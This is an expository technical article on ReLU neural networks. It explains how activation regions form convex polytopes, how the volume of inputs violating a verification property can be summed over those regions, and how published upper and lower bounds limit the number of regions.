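# Counting the linear regions of a ReLU network and summing their volumes

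## The violating volume as a sum over activation regions

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units apply the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u). Each hidden unit, or neuron, takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called its bias, and passes on the result if it is positive or zero otherwise. The network therefore computes a continuous function made up of flat pieces. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz et al., 2025) surveys the consequences of this structure. Each piece lies over a polyhedron, a set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, so the tools of linear optimization apply to a trained network.

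Neural network verification tries to prove statements about such a function for every input in some range, whereas testing only tries a sample. The usual question is whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output, but one can also ask for the volume of inputs that do. Volumes are harder to compute when a set is given as a union of overlapping polytopes, because adding up the polytopes' volumes counts the shared parts more than once. The pieces of a ReLU network do not overlap, so we can add the volumes of the parts that lead to forbidden outputs. But there may be a great many pieces, and the main doubt about the method is whether their number is as bad an obstacle to exact answers as overlap would have been.

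### The network, the domain and the property

Take a network with n inputs and m hidden layers, already trained, so that all weights and biases are constants. Write u₀ = x for the input. Hidden layer k computes

zₖ = Wₖuₖ₋₁ + bₖ,  uₖ = ReLU(zₖ),

where Wₖ is a matrix of weights, bₖ is a vector of biases, and ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. A last layer without ReLU turns uₘ into the output f(x) = Wuₘ + b. The entries of zₖ are the pre-activations of layer k. A neuron is active at x if its pre-activation there is positive, and inactive if it is zero or negative. Convolutional layers are a special case of this set-up, and Huchette and colleagues note that additional units can emulate connections that skip a layer, so the restriction to plain layered networks costs less than it may seem to.

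The input domain D is a polytope with positive volume, such as a box. The property is a statement about the outputs for inputs in D. Suppose an output y violates the property when it satisfies every linear inequality in the system Gy > g. The violating set is then V = {x ∈ D : G f(x) > g}. Its volume vol(V) is the violating volume, and vol(V)/vol(D) is the violation rate.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, use much the same set-up. They state a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output, and the postcondition is the negation of what one wants, so an input that meets both is a counterexample. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, work from the other side and measure the inputs that satisfy the property. Their running example is a small network with two hidden layers of ten neurons. It takes a position in a 2-by-2 square and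 outputs one of four parking lots. One quantitative property is that, over the unit square that makes up the first lot, the network chooses the first lot on at least 90 percent of the area. (A wrong answer can favour any of three other lots, so the violating set here is a union. Measuring the correct part and subtracting it from the whole gets around that.)

A standard verifier answers SAT when it finds a violating input and UNSAT when none exists. As Marzari and colleagues point out, two networks both get SAT even if one fails on a tiny part of the domain and the other on half of it. The rate can be used to rank them, and a developer can also try to reduce it during training. The rate still gives the yes-or-no answer, at least when the violating inequalities are strict. Because f is continuous, every violating input then has a small neighbourhood of other violating inputs, so the rate is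 zero exactly when the property holds.

Marzari and colleagues interpret the rate as the probability of failure for inputs drawn uniformly from the domain. The inputs to a deployed controller are rarely uniform, so finding its probability of failure would require integrating their density over V, which is a harder computation on the same pieces.

### Why an activation region is a convex polytope

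An activation pattern a lists whether each hidden neuron is active or inactive. The activation region Rₐ is the set of all inputs that produce this pattern. Induction over the layers shows that Rₐ has a simple shape, which is not obvious because the state of a neuron deep in the network depends on everything before it.

The claim for layer k is that the inputs matching a on the first k layers form a convex set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, and that uₖ is an affine function of x (a linear function plus a constant) on that set. For k = 0 there is nothing to match, so the set is the whole input space, and u₀ = x.

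Now suppose the claim holds for layer k − 1. On the set reached so far, uₖ₋₁ is affine in x, so zₖ = Wₖuₖ₋₁ + bₖ is too. For each neuron of layer k, the pattern requires the pre-activation to be above zero if the neuron is active and at most zero if it is inactive, which is a linear inequality in x. Each inequality intersects the set with a half-space, so the set stays convex. With the neurons' states fixed, ReLU keeps the coordinates of the active neurons and replaces the others with zero. This operation is linear, so uₖ is affine in x and the claim holds for layer k.

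After the last hidden layer, the set is Rₐ itself, defined by one inequality per hidden neuron, and the network's output on it is a single affine function fₐ(x) = Aₐx + cₐ. Intersecting Rₐ with D adds the domain's inequalities and makes the set bounded, so it is a polytope, except that it may not include all of its faces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove convexity by this induction in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* and show that it works for any piecewise linear activation function, including leaky ReLU.

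An example from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) illustrates the steps. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and no biases. The first layer has pre-activations x₁, x₂ and −x₂. If its outputs are p, q and r, the second layer has pre-activations −p + q − r, q and r. The network's output is the second layer's first output minus its second plus its third.

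In the pattern 110110, 1 means active and 0 means inactive. The first three digits require x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0, so the first layer outputs x₁, x₂ and 0. The second layer's pre-activations are then x₂ − x₁, x₂ and 0, and the last three digits require x₂ − x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 and 0 ≤ 0. Together these conditions define the wedge 0 < x₁ < x₂, where the network computes (x₂ − x₁) − x₂ = −x₁.

An algorithm in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) keeps only an affine map and a list of inequalities for each region. These are all we need to know about the network to compute the volume.

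### The additivity identity

The violating volume is

vol(V) = Σₐ vol( Rₐ ∩ D ∩ {x : G fₐ(x) > g} ),

where the sum runs over all activation patterns a.

Every input in D has exactly one activation pattern, because each pre-activation is either positive or not. The regions Rₐ therefore cover D and are disjoint, so V is the disjoint union of the sets V ∩ Rₐ. On Rₐ the functions f and fₐ agree, so V ∩ Rₐ is the set of points of Rₐ ∩ D with G fₐ(x) > g. Substituting fₐ(x) = Aₐx + cₐ turns this condition into GAₐx > g − Gcₐ, which is again a system of linear inequalities in x. Every term of the sum is thus the volume of one convex polytope. Because these polytopes are disjoint and there are finitely many of them, their volumes add up to the volume of V, as claimed.

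A network with s hidden neurons has 2ˢ conceivable activation patterns. Most of them usually occur for no input, and some occur only on flat sets, such as a line in the plane, which have no volume. Only full-dimensional activation regions that meet D can contribute nonzero terms to the sum. The region count M is the number of these regions.

Zhang and colleagues call sets of this form a "disjoint union of polytopes". Averages of other quantities can also be written as sums over activation regions. For instance, *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks* (2020) expresses a network's mean sensitivity over its input space as the sum of each region's sensitivity times its volume. Each region has a single sensitivity value, but it can be partly safe and partly violating, so the violating volume must include only the part of each region where the violating inequalities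 hold.

### An example on the unit square

Let D be the unit square, with inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and let the network have one hidden layer with two neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1),  h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),  y = h₁ + h₂.

An output y > 1/2 violates the property. The neuron h₁ switches on across the line x₁ + x₂ = 1, and h₂ across the line x₁ = x₂. These lines are the diagonals of the square, so they divide it into four activation regions, each a triangle of area 1/4.

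| Active neurons | Triangle | Output y | Violating part | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | left | 0 | none | 0 |
| h₁ | top | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | triangle with corners (1/2, 1), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) | 1/16 |
| h₂ | bottom | x₁ − x₂ | triangle with corners (1/2, 0), (1, 0), (3/4, 1/4) | 1/16 |
| both | right | 2x₁ − 1 | trapezoid with corners (3/4, 1/4), (1, 0), (1, 1), (3/4, 3/4) | 3/16 |

Both small triangles have a base of 1/2 and a height of 1/4. The trapezoid has parallel sides of 1/2 and 1 that are 1/4 apart. The total area is 5/16. The square has area 1, so the violation rate is also 5/16, or 31.25 percent.

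There is another way to describe the same set. For any numbers s and t, ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) is the largest of 0, s, t and s + t. So y is the largest of 0, x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂ and 2x₁ − 1, and it exceeds 1/2 exactly when at least one of these does. The violating set is therefore the union of three parts of the square:

- x₁ + x₂ > 3/2, with area 1/8
- x₁ − x₂ > 1/2, with area 1/8
- x₁ > 3/4, with area 1/4

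These areas add to 1/2, which is too large because the strip x₁ > 3/4 overlaps both corner triangles. Each triangle has area 1/8, and all but a tip of area 1/32 lies in the strip, so each overlap has area 3/32. The two triangles do not meet inside the square, since adding their inequalities gives x₁ > 1. Subtracting the two overlaps gives 1/2 − 3/32 − 3/32 = 5/16, as before.

The correction is easy for three sets, but for k sets the general rule, inclusion-exclusion, has up to 2ᵏ − 1 terms, one for each nonempty choice of sets to intersect. The sum over regions needs no such correction because each term keeps its activation conditions. In the region where both neurons are active, those conditions trim the strip x₁ > 3/4 to the trapezoid, and the parts they cut off are each counted once, in the top and bottom triangles.

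The union of half-planes also depends on both output weights being positive, which makes y convex and hence equal to the largest of its affine pieces. If the output is instead y = h₁ − h₂, the piece for two active neurons becomes 2x₂ − 1. At the point (0.1, 0.85) this piece equals 0.7, but both neurons are inactive there and the true output is 0. Dropping the activation conditions would therefore give the wrong set, and correcting for overlap would not fix it. The region sum still works. The top triangle contributes 1/16, the part of the right triangle with x₂ > 3/4 contributes 1/32, and the other two triangles contribute nothing, so the violating area is 3/32.

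### Boundaries, and inputs on a grid

Neighbouring regions share a boundary, along which some pre-activation, as an affine function of x, crosses zero. The boundary therefore lies in a hyperplane and has volume zero, so the sum of the volumes does not depend on which region includes it. We can also replace each region by its closure or its interior without changing the sum.

The distinction between a count and a volume matters when inputs are discrete. Marzari and colleagues define their problem as counting the inputs that violate a property. Their analysis assumes that the inputs lie on a grid, though they note that their method does not depend on this. With a step of 0.01, the unit square has 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points, and in their small example 8,951 of these (87.7 percent) violate the property. For continuous inputs, *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024)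 treats the count as the portion of the input space that violates the property, which is again a volume.

In the example with y = h₁ + h₂, the same grid has 650 violating points in each of the top and bottom triangles and 1,875 in the right triangle, if a neuron with pre-activation zero counts as inactive. The total of 3,175 is correct and is 31.1 percent of the grid, close to the exact 31.25 percent. Of these points, 50 lie on the diagonals, so a program that uses closed regions counts them twice and gets 3,225, while one that uses open regions misses them and gets 3,125. Changing y > 1/2 to y ≥ 1/2 also changes the count, because it adds 101 grid points on the edge of the violating set, but it adds no area.

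Careless treatment of zero can also make the volume wrong when a pre-activation is zero on an entire full-dimensional region. This happens in the network of Stargalla and colleagues above, where the third neuron of the second layer has pre-activation 0 everywhere on the wedge 0 < x₁ < x₂. If zero counts as inactive, the wedge belongs only to the pattern 110110. Hanin and Rolnick define activation regions with strict inequalities on both sides, so under their definition the wedge belongs to no region and its volume is left out of the sum. A program that tests only closed inequalities accepts both 110110 and 110111, since 0 ≤ 0 and 0 ≥ 0 are both true, and it adds the wedge's volume twice.

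Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) show in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements* that almost all ReLU networks are what they call generic and transversal, which rules such cases out. The closures of the activation regions then form the cells of a polyhedral complex, so any two that meet do so in a common face. The exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights and biases, but they include some networks that people build. In a network without biases, every pre-activation in a layer is exactly zero wherever all neurons in the previous layer are inactive. A neuron whose weights and bias are all zero, for example after pruning, has zero pre-activation on the whole input space. The half-open convention, which treats a neuron as active when its pre-activation is above zero and inactive otherwise, handles all these cases.

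### Six meanings of "region"

Papers that count the "linear regions" of ReLU networks do not all define the term the same way. Stargalla and colleagues sorted 22 papers by the definition they use and found six definitions that are not equivalent. The last column of the table gives the count under each definition for their small network, which computes max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)) on the whole plane.

| Count | Name | Meaning | Convex? | Can two of them overlap? | Example |
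|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | activation region | all inputs with one activation pattern | yes | no | 7 |
| R₂ | proper activation region | an activation region of full dimension | yes | no | 5 |
| R₃ | convex region | a full-dimensional cell of a polyhedral complex that has as few such cells as possible, with the function affine on each | yes | only in shared faces | 4 |
| R₄ | open connected region | a maximal open connected set on which the function is affine | not always | no | 3 |
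| R₅ | closed connected region | a maximal closed connected set of full dimension on which the function is affine | not always | yes, in flat slices | 3 |
| R₆ | affine region | a maximal set of full dimension on which the function is affine, in one part or several | not always | yes, in flat slices | 3 |

The counts always satisfy R₆ ≤ R₅ ≤ R₄ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₂ ≤ R₁, and the example shows where some of the differences come from. Two of its seven activation regions are half-lines on the axis x₂ = 0, so five have full dimension. The network computes the same function −x₂ on two of those five, the quadrants below the axis. Together they form a half-plane, which is convex, so merging them leaves four regions. The network also computes −x₂ on the wedge 0 < x₂ < x₁, which borders the half-plane, but their union has a reflex angle and so is not convex. The count is therefore four if the regions must be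 convex, and three otherwise.

The difference between R₄ and R₅ is subtler. *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (Zanotti, 2025) gives a function of two variables with five open pieces but only four closed ones. The function equals −x₁ on two separate areas of the plane, which are connected by a segment of the line x₂ = −x₁. On that segment the function equals x₂, and therefore also −x₁, so the two areas and the segment form one closed connected set, even though the segment runs through the interior of another piece. Zanotti thereby corrected an earlier claim by Chen and colleagues that closed pieces cannot overlap in this way. *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025) contains a function with 7 distinct affine parts that needs 8 connected pieces or 10 convex ones, and placing shifted copies of it side by side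 makes the differences between these counts arbitrarily large.

For the violating volume, overlap turns out to be harmless under every one of the six definitions. Two different affine functions agree at most on a hyperplane, so closed connected regions or affine regions can share only sets of volume zero. Summing over any of the six kinds would give the right total. What separates them is how easily one can measure a single term. Open connected, closed connected and affine regions need not be convex, so one would have to cut them into convex parts first. Convex regions avoid this and might give a shorter sum, but a function can have several minimal complexes, and one has to find one of them by working out which pieces fit together. The inequalities of an activation region can be read directly off the weights. Dropping the flat ones loses no volume. Hence M counts proper activation regions,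 those of R₂, restricted to the ones that meet the input domain in a set of full dimension. "Linear region" without further qualification means the open connected kind, which is also how Hanin and Rolnick define it. (None of the six is easy to count: Stargalla and colleagues prove all six counts #P-hard, at least as hard as counting all satisfying assignments of a logical formula, even with one hidden layer.)

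Summing over activation regions rather than linear regions usually adds few terms. Hanin and Rolnick show that the closure of every linear region is the closure of a union of activation regions, so there are never more linear regions than activation regions. They also show that, except for a set of parameters of measure zero, the network has different gradients on any two activation regions where every layer has at least one active neuron. Two such regions therefore cannot belong to the same linear region. The main exception is when a whole layer is inactive. The output is then constant whatever the neurons in earlier layers do, so many activation regions can merge into one linear region.

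A network can be built to make the gap arbitrarily large. Take one input t and, for each i from 1 to k, the two neurons ReLU(t − i) and ReLU(i − t), with output weights 1 and −1. Each weighted pair sums to t − i, so the network computes a single affine function, and R₃, R₄, R₅ and R₆ are all 1. But the neurons switch at k different points, which gives k + 1 full-dimensional activation regions, and R₁ is 2k + 1 because each switching point also has its own pattern. Zanotti proves that a function on ℝᵈ with N distinct affine parts needs at most on the order of Nᵈ⁺¹ convex pieces. No bound in terms of N and d alone can hold for M, because M depends on how the weights represent the function. Networks that compute the same function have the same violating volume, but the number of terms in the sum can range from one to thousands.

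## How many regions a network can have at most

The region count M determines how many terms the sum for the violating volume has. The number of inputs and the layer widths limit M, whatever the weights are. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) traced the one-layer case to the old geometry question of how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut a space into. Most later bounds come from answering that question once for each layer.

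### One hidden layer

In a single hidden layer with n neurons and d inputs, each neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane, the set where its pre-activation is zero. The activation regions are therefore the pieces into which these n hyperplanes cut ℝᵈ. Let r(n, d) be the largest possible number of pieces.

Add the hyperplanes one at a time. Suppose n − 1 of them are in place, making at most r(n − 1, d) pieces. The new hyperplane is itself a space of dimension d − 1. The old ones cut it into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) parts, just as old lines cut a new line into intervals. Each part lies inside one old piece and splits it in two, so the number of pieces grows by the number of parts:

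r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one piece, and a single point is always one piece, so r(0, d) = r(n, 0) = 1. Write C(n, j) for the number of ways to choose j things out of n. These numbers satisfy C(n, j) = C(n − 1, j) + C(n − 1, j − 1), and it follows by induction that

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

Three lines cut the plane into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 pieces, so at least one of the eight patterns of three neurons never occurs. When d is at least n, the sum is 2ⁿ and every pattern can occur. When n is much larger than d, the sum grows only like nᵈ/d!. With 5 inputs, 50 neurons make at most 2,369,936 regions, while the number of patterns is 2⁵⁰ ≈ 10¹⁵.

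Papers on neural networks usually credit this formula to Thomas Zaslavsky (1975), though *Using activation histograms to bound the number of affine regions* (Hinz, 2021) credits the nineteenth-century geometer Ludwig Schläfli. Hyperplanes reach the maximum exactly when they are in general position. The formula also holds inside a convex domain D, because the same induction works there. Restricting to D need not lower the maximum, since shrinking the whole arrangement can bring all its crossings into D.

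### Three upper bounds for deep networks

A neuron in a deeper layer can switch on or off more than once along a line. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives an example with one input x. The first layer has the neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(1 − x), and one neuron in the second layer has the pre-activation 4 ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(1 − x) − 3. This equals −2x − 1 for negative x, 2x − 1 between 0 and 1, and 4x − 3 beyond 1, so it is zero at −1/2 and 1/2. Together the three neurons cut the line at four points (−1/2, 0, 1/2 and 1) and make five regions, whereas three neurons in one layer could make at most four.

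Within one region of the earlier layers, a neuron's pre-activation is affine, so the neuron switches on or off across at most one hyperplane. The better upper bounds depend on this fact.

From here on, n₀ is the number of inputs, n₁, …, nₘ are the widths of the m hidden layers, and N is the total number of hidden neurons. The running example is a network with 2 inputs and hidden layers of 2 and 4 neurons.

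*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) gives the crudest bound, 2ᴺ, which is the number of conceivable patterns. In the example, that is 2⁶ = 64.

Guido Montúfar improved on this in 2017 by applying the one-layer formula to each layer in turn. Inside one region of layers 1 to k − 1, the neurons of layer k act as nₖ hyperplanes. The information that reaches them has passed through every earlier layer, so it has at most dₖ = min(n₀, …, nₖ₋₁) dimensions. Layer k therefore cuts each region into at most r(nₖ, dₖ) pieces, and the total is at most the product

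r(n₁, d₁) · r(n₂, d₂) · … · r(nₘ, dₘ).

In the example, the first layer makes at most 4 regions and the second cuts each of them into at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11, for a total of at most 44.

Serra and colleagues noticed that later layers can't cut every region of a layer into as many pieces as the product allows. Where both first-layer neurons are active, the four neurons of the next layer can still make at most 11 pieces. Where only one is active, the first layer's output lies on a line, which four neurons can cut into at most 5 pieces. Where both are inactive, the output is a single point, which no later layer can cut. The network therefore has at most 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22 regions.

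In this case the bound of 22 is exact. Let the first layer compute p = ReLU(x₁) and q = ReLU(x₂), and let the four neurons of the second layer switch across the lines

p + q/4 = 1,  p/2 + q/3 = 1,  p/3 + q/2 = 1,  p/4 + q = 1.

Each pair of these lines crosses at a point where p and q are both positive, and no three lines share a point. The quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are both positive therefore has 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 pieces. The lines meet the positive p-axis at 1, 2, 3 and 4, so they cut the quadrant x₁ > 0 > x₂ into 5 strips, and likewise the quadrant x₂ > 0 > x₁. The quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are both negative stays whole. This gives 11 + 5 + 5 + 1 = 22 regions, all of which appear in the square from −1 to 5 on each axis.

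### The proof by recurrence

To turn this observation into a theorem, Serra and colleagues track the dimension of each region's image. The image is the set of values that the current layer outputs as x ranges over the region.

If a region's image after layer k − 1 has dimension d, the pre-activations of layer k on that region are affine functions of x whose weight vectors span at most d dimensions. A step perpendicular to all these vectors changes no pre-activation and so crosses no hyperplane, which means we can count the pieces in a d-dimensional space. Layer k therefore cuts the region into at most r(nₖ, d) pieces. On a piece where the number of active neurons in layer k is a, the other coordinates of the output are zero, so the new image has dimension at most a. An affine map cannot raise the dimension of a set, so the new image also has dimension at most d, and no later layer can restore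 a lost dimension.

Let R(k, d) be an upper bound on the number of final regions that layers k to m can make out of one region whose image has dimension d. For the last layer, R(m, d) = r(nₘ, d). For an earlier layer we need to know how many pieces have how many active neurons, since pieces with more active neurons may keep more dimensions and later split into more regions. The worst case has as many such pieces as possible. At most C(nₖ, j) pieces can have exactly j inactive neurons, because there are only that many ways to choose them. So allow one piece with no inactive neuron, nₖ pieces with one, C(nₖ, 2) pieces with two, and so on. At j = d this uses up the total of r(nₖ, d) exactly (or at j = nₖ, if the layer has fewer than d neurons). The result is

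R(k, d) = Σⱼ C(nₖ, j) · R(k + 1, min(nₖ − j, d)),

where j runs from 0 to min(nₖ, d). The bound for the whole network is R(1, n₀), because before the first layer there is one region, the input space, of dimension n₀.

In the running example, R(2, 2) = 11, R(2, 1) = 5 and R(2, 0) = 1, so R(1, 2) = 1 · 11 + 2 · 5 + 1 · 1 = 22. If we replace min(nₖ − j, d) with the cruder limit min(nₖ, d), the sum factors into Montúfar's product.

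Letting j run only up to the rank of the weight matrix Wₖ tightens the recurrence slightly when that rank is low. The proof counts activation patterns, so the bound applies directly to M. It also applies to the number of linear regions, which is never larger than M.

### Networks with many regions, by folding

An upper bound on its own might be far too pessimistic. Montúfar and colleagues showed that the maximum really does grow exponentially with depth, using layers that fold their input. Take one input x between 0 and 1, and combine three neurons as

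F(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(6x − 2) + ReLU(6x − 4).

F rises from 0 to 1 on the first third of the interval, falls back to 0 on the second, and rises to 1 again on the last. This lays the three thirds on top of each other, like folding a strip of paper twice. The next layer can work on F(x) instead of x because its weights can form this sum. Any cut it makes in the values of F(x) between 0 and 1 then appears in all three thirds of the original interval. If the second layer computes F again, F(F(x)) has 9 linear pieces, and m layers give 3ᵐ.

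The folds can differ in length. Huchette and colleagues give an example with four neurons whose zigzag turns at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9. Each of its four pieces still covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so m layers give 4ᵐ slopes.

F wastes one region, however. To the left of 0 its three neurons are all inactive, so F is constant there and no later layer can make a cut. Serra and colleagues avoid the waste by turning one neuron around. For three neurons, their recipe gives

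G(x) = 5 − ReLU(10.5x − 1.5) + ReLU(7x − 3) − ReLU(5 − 7x).

This function takes the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 at the points 0, 1/7, 3/7, 5/7, 1 and is linear between them. The last of the three neurons is active on the left, so at least one neuron is active on every piece, and G has four slopes while F has three.

A layer of nₖ neurons cuts a line into at most nₖ + 1 pieces, so the number of regions of a network with one input is at most the product of all the (nₖ + 1). Serra and colleagues prove that this product is the exact maximum whenever every layer has at least three neurons. Twelve neurons in four layers of three can make 4⁴ = 256 regions, whereas folding with F would give 3 · 3 · 3 · 4 = 108. The same twelve neurons in one layer can make only 13. Two neurons per layer are too few to reach the product. If every piece is to have an active neuron, the two must point towards each other,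 and then the slope of the middle piece is the sum of the slopes of the outer two, so the slopes cannot alternate between up and down.

For several inputs, divide the neurons of each layer into n₀ equal groups and let each group fold one coordinate. With 2 inputs and 6 neurons per layer, each coordinate folds into 4 pieces, so the unit square becomes a grid of 16 cells, each of which the layer maps onto the whole square. The last layer need not fold anything, so its hyperplanes can be in general position. This gives a network with

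(⌊n₁/n₀⌋ + 1)^n₀ · … · (⌊nₘ₋₁/n₀⌋ + 1)^n₀ · r(nₘ, n₀)

regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, provided that every layer has at least 3n₀ neurons. The 2014 version lacks the "+ 1" and needs only n₀ neurons per layer.

*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2020) cites a comparison by Montúfar of the upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of inputs and layers. As the widths grow, the ratio of the 2017 product (the upper bound) to the 2014 folding bound (the lower bound) is eventually at most e^(n₀(m − 1)). Both bounds therefore grow at the same rate in the widths, which leaves only a constant factor unknown, though it can be huge.

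Montúfar and colleagues note that a small enough change to a folding network's weights leaves at least as many linear regions as before, because each region has positive volume. Networks with this many regions therefore fill a set of positive volume in the space of weights, though that set may be so small that training never comes near it.

### Narrow layers and many inputs

A narrow layer lowers the bound most when it is near the input, because later layers cannot restore the dimensions it removes. Serra and colleagues call this the bottleneck effect. For two hidden layers with n₁ and n₂ neurons, their bound simplifies to r(n₁ + n₂, n₁) when the input has at least as many dimensions as the wider layer has neurons. Suppose a network takes an image of several hundred pixels and has 22 neurons in two hidden layers. With widths 1 and 21, the bound is 23. The first layer outputs a single number,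 so the hyperplanes of the 21 neurons in the second layer are all parallel in the input space. Widths 11 and 11 give 2,449,868, and widths 21 and 1 give 4,194,303, which is one less than 2²².

Moving neurons towards the input does not always raise the bound. With 4 inputs, the bound is 47 for widths 3, 2, 1 but 46 for widths 4, 1, 1, because the second network has a new bottleneck in its middle layer. When there are few inputs, the input itself is the bottleneck.

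Whether depth helps depends on that last case. The table shows four ways to divide 12 hidden neurons. The entries for networks with one input or one layer are exact maxima, and the others are upper bounds from the recurrence.

| Hidden layers | 1 input | 2 inputs | 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| one layer of 12 | 13 | 79 | 4,096 |
| two layers of 6 | 49 | 484 | 2,510 |
| three layers of 4 | 125 | 1,331 | 1,634 |
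| four layers of 3 | 256 | 1,024 | 1,028 |

With one input, every extra layer raises the bound, because the regions stay one-dimensional as long as one neuron in each layer is active, and folding multiplies their number. With 12 inputs, extra layers lower the bound. A single layer can place 12 hyperplanes so that all 2¹² activation patterns occur, while in a deep network every inactive neuron in an early layer can reduce the region's dimension for all later layers. With two inputs, the bound is largest at an intermediate depth.

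Serra and colleagues prove that if there are at least as many inputs as hidden neurons, a deep network with m layers of equal width has a smaller maximum number of regions than a one-layer network with the same number of neurons. The ratio of the deep maximum to the one-layer maximum tends to zero as m grows. Earlier bounds could not show this, because with enough inputs they are no smaller than the one-layer maximum. The result does not suggest that sums for deep networks on images will be short, because both maxima are still exponential in the number of neurons.

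A residual network uses connections that skip layers to add a layer's input to its output, so a region can keep its dimensions even where many neurons are inactive. In *A General Computational Framework to Measure the Expressiveness of Complex Networks*, Xie, Chen and Li (2020) extend the upper bounds to networks with skip connections and find that these connections raise the bound in most cases.

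### Sharper bounds since 2018

The recurrence for R(k, d) still overestimates the number of regions, for two reasons. First, it assumes that each layer reaches its worst case in every region at once, although the layer's weights are the same in all regions. Hinz reduces this overestimate by bounding groups of several layers together. Second, the recurrence assumes a distribution of active neurons that may be impossible even for a single layer. With four neurons and one input, it allows one interval with all four active and four intervals with three active. But moving away from the interval where all are active turns off one more neuron at each switching point, so only that interval's neighbors, of which there are at most two, can have three active neurons. The best achievable distribution is one interval with four active neurons, two with three and two with two.

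Xie and colleagues extend this correction to higher dimensions. They add one hyperplane at a time, as in the derivation of r(n, d), but keep a separate count for each number of active neurons. For four neurons and two inputs, one of the 11 pieces now has one active neuron instead of the two assumed in the older bound. This lowers the table's bound for three layers of four neurons from 1,331 to 1,175. The correction doesn't lower the bound for wide layers with few inputs, because every piece still has enough active neurons under the corrected distribution to keep all its dimensions.

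This built on earlier work by Hinz and van de Geer, who wrote the computation as a product of matrices, one for each layer. The bound 2ᴺ, Montúfar's product and the bound of Serra and colleagues are special cases. The matrices also make it easy to see how the bounds grow with depth. For n inputs and layers of n neurons each, with n odd, the bound of Serra and colleagues grows by a factor of about 2ⁿ⁻¹ per layer in the long run. Their own closed formula had given a larger factor, about 6.5 per layer instead of 4 for n = 3.

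All these bounds depend only on the network's shape. Serra and Ramalingam (2020), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, also use the trained weights. Beyond the first hidden layer, a neuron's inputs are ReLU outputs, so they are never negative. A neuron there with a zero or negative bias can therefore become active only if an active neuron in the previous layer feeds it with a positive weight. Similarly, a neuron with a positive bias can switch off only if an active neuron feeds it with a negative weight. So when few neurons of layer k − 1 are active, many neurons of layer k may be unable to switch, and these contribute no hyperplane.

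For each layer and each k, the method computes how many of the layer's neurons can be active and how many can be unstable when k neurons of the previous layer are active. These numbers replace the layer's width in the recurrence. The count also excludes neurons that never switch between active and inactive within the input domain.

Serra and Ramalingam tested the new bound on small classifiers of handwritten digits, with 22 neurons in two hidden layers followed by 10 output units. With widths 1 and 21, it closed 73 percent of the gap between the 2018 bound and the true number of regions, and with widths 21 and 1 it closed 98 percent. But when both layers had at least six neurons, it never closed more than 2 percent. So knowing the weights improves this bound mainly when a layer is very narrow, and practical networks seldom have such layers.

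More recent work mostly studies other kinds of network. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (2025) gives explicit formulas for the folding layers of 2014 and studies networks whose weights take only three values. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) studies Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have an adjustable function of one variable on every connection. It also reviews earlier results for convolutional, graph and maxout networks. These results give exact or sharp maxima for one layer, but upper and lower bounds that do not quite match for several layers. The bounds for deep ReLU networks do not quite match either, except in the case of one input, where the maximum is known exactly.

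### What the maximum means for one network

The bounds take almost no time to compute, so it makes sense to evaluate them before trying to list any regions. The next table gives the bounds for the running example, a network with the shape of Zhang and colleagues' parking-lot classifier, and a network from ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and a standard test case in verification.

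| Bound on the largest possible number of regions | 2 inputs, layers of 2 and 4 | 2 inputs, two layers of 10 | ACAS Xu: 5 inputs, six layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| upper: number of patterns, 2ᴺ | 64 | 1,048,576 | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ |
| upper: Montúfar's product of layer sums | 44 | 3,136 | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| upper: recurrence of Serra and colleagues | 22 | 3,136 | 1.8 × 10³⁸ |
| lower: folding, Serra and colleagues | layers too narrow | 2,016 | 2.6 × 10³² |
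| lower: folding, Montúfar and colleagues | 11 | 1,400 | 2.4 × 10³¹ |

For the parking-lot classifier, the upper bound guarantees that the sum for the violating volume has at most 3,136 terms, whatever weights training produced. Each term is the area of a polygon.

For ACAS Xu, the upper bound is the sixth power of 2,369,936, the one-layer maximum for 50 neurons and 5 inputs. Tracking dimensions does not lower it, because a region loses a dimension only if fewer than five of the 50 neurons in some layer are active, and the recurrence always allows at least 45 active neurons. The correction by Xie and colleagues does not change it either. The lower bound is 11²⁵ times 2,369,936. The true maximum for this shape is therefore between about 2.6 × 10³² and 1.8 × 10³⁸, which differ by a factor of roughly 700,000. Most of these regions are due to depth, since the same 300 neurons in one layer could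 make at most 2.0 × 10¹⁰ regions.

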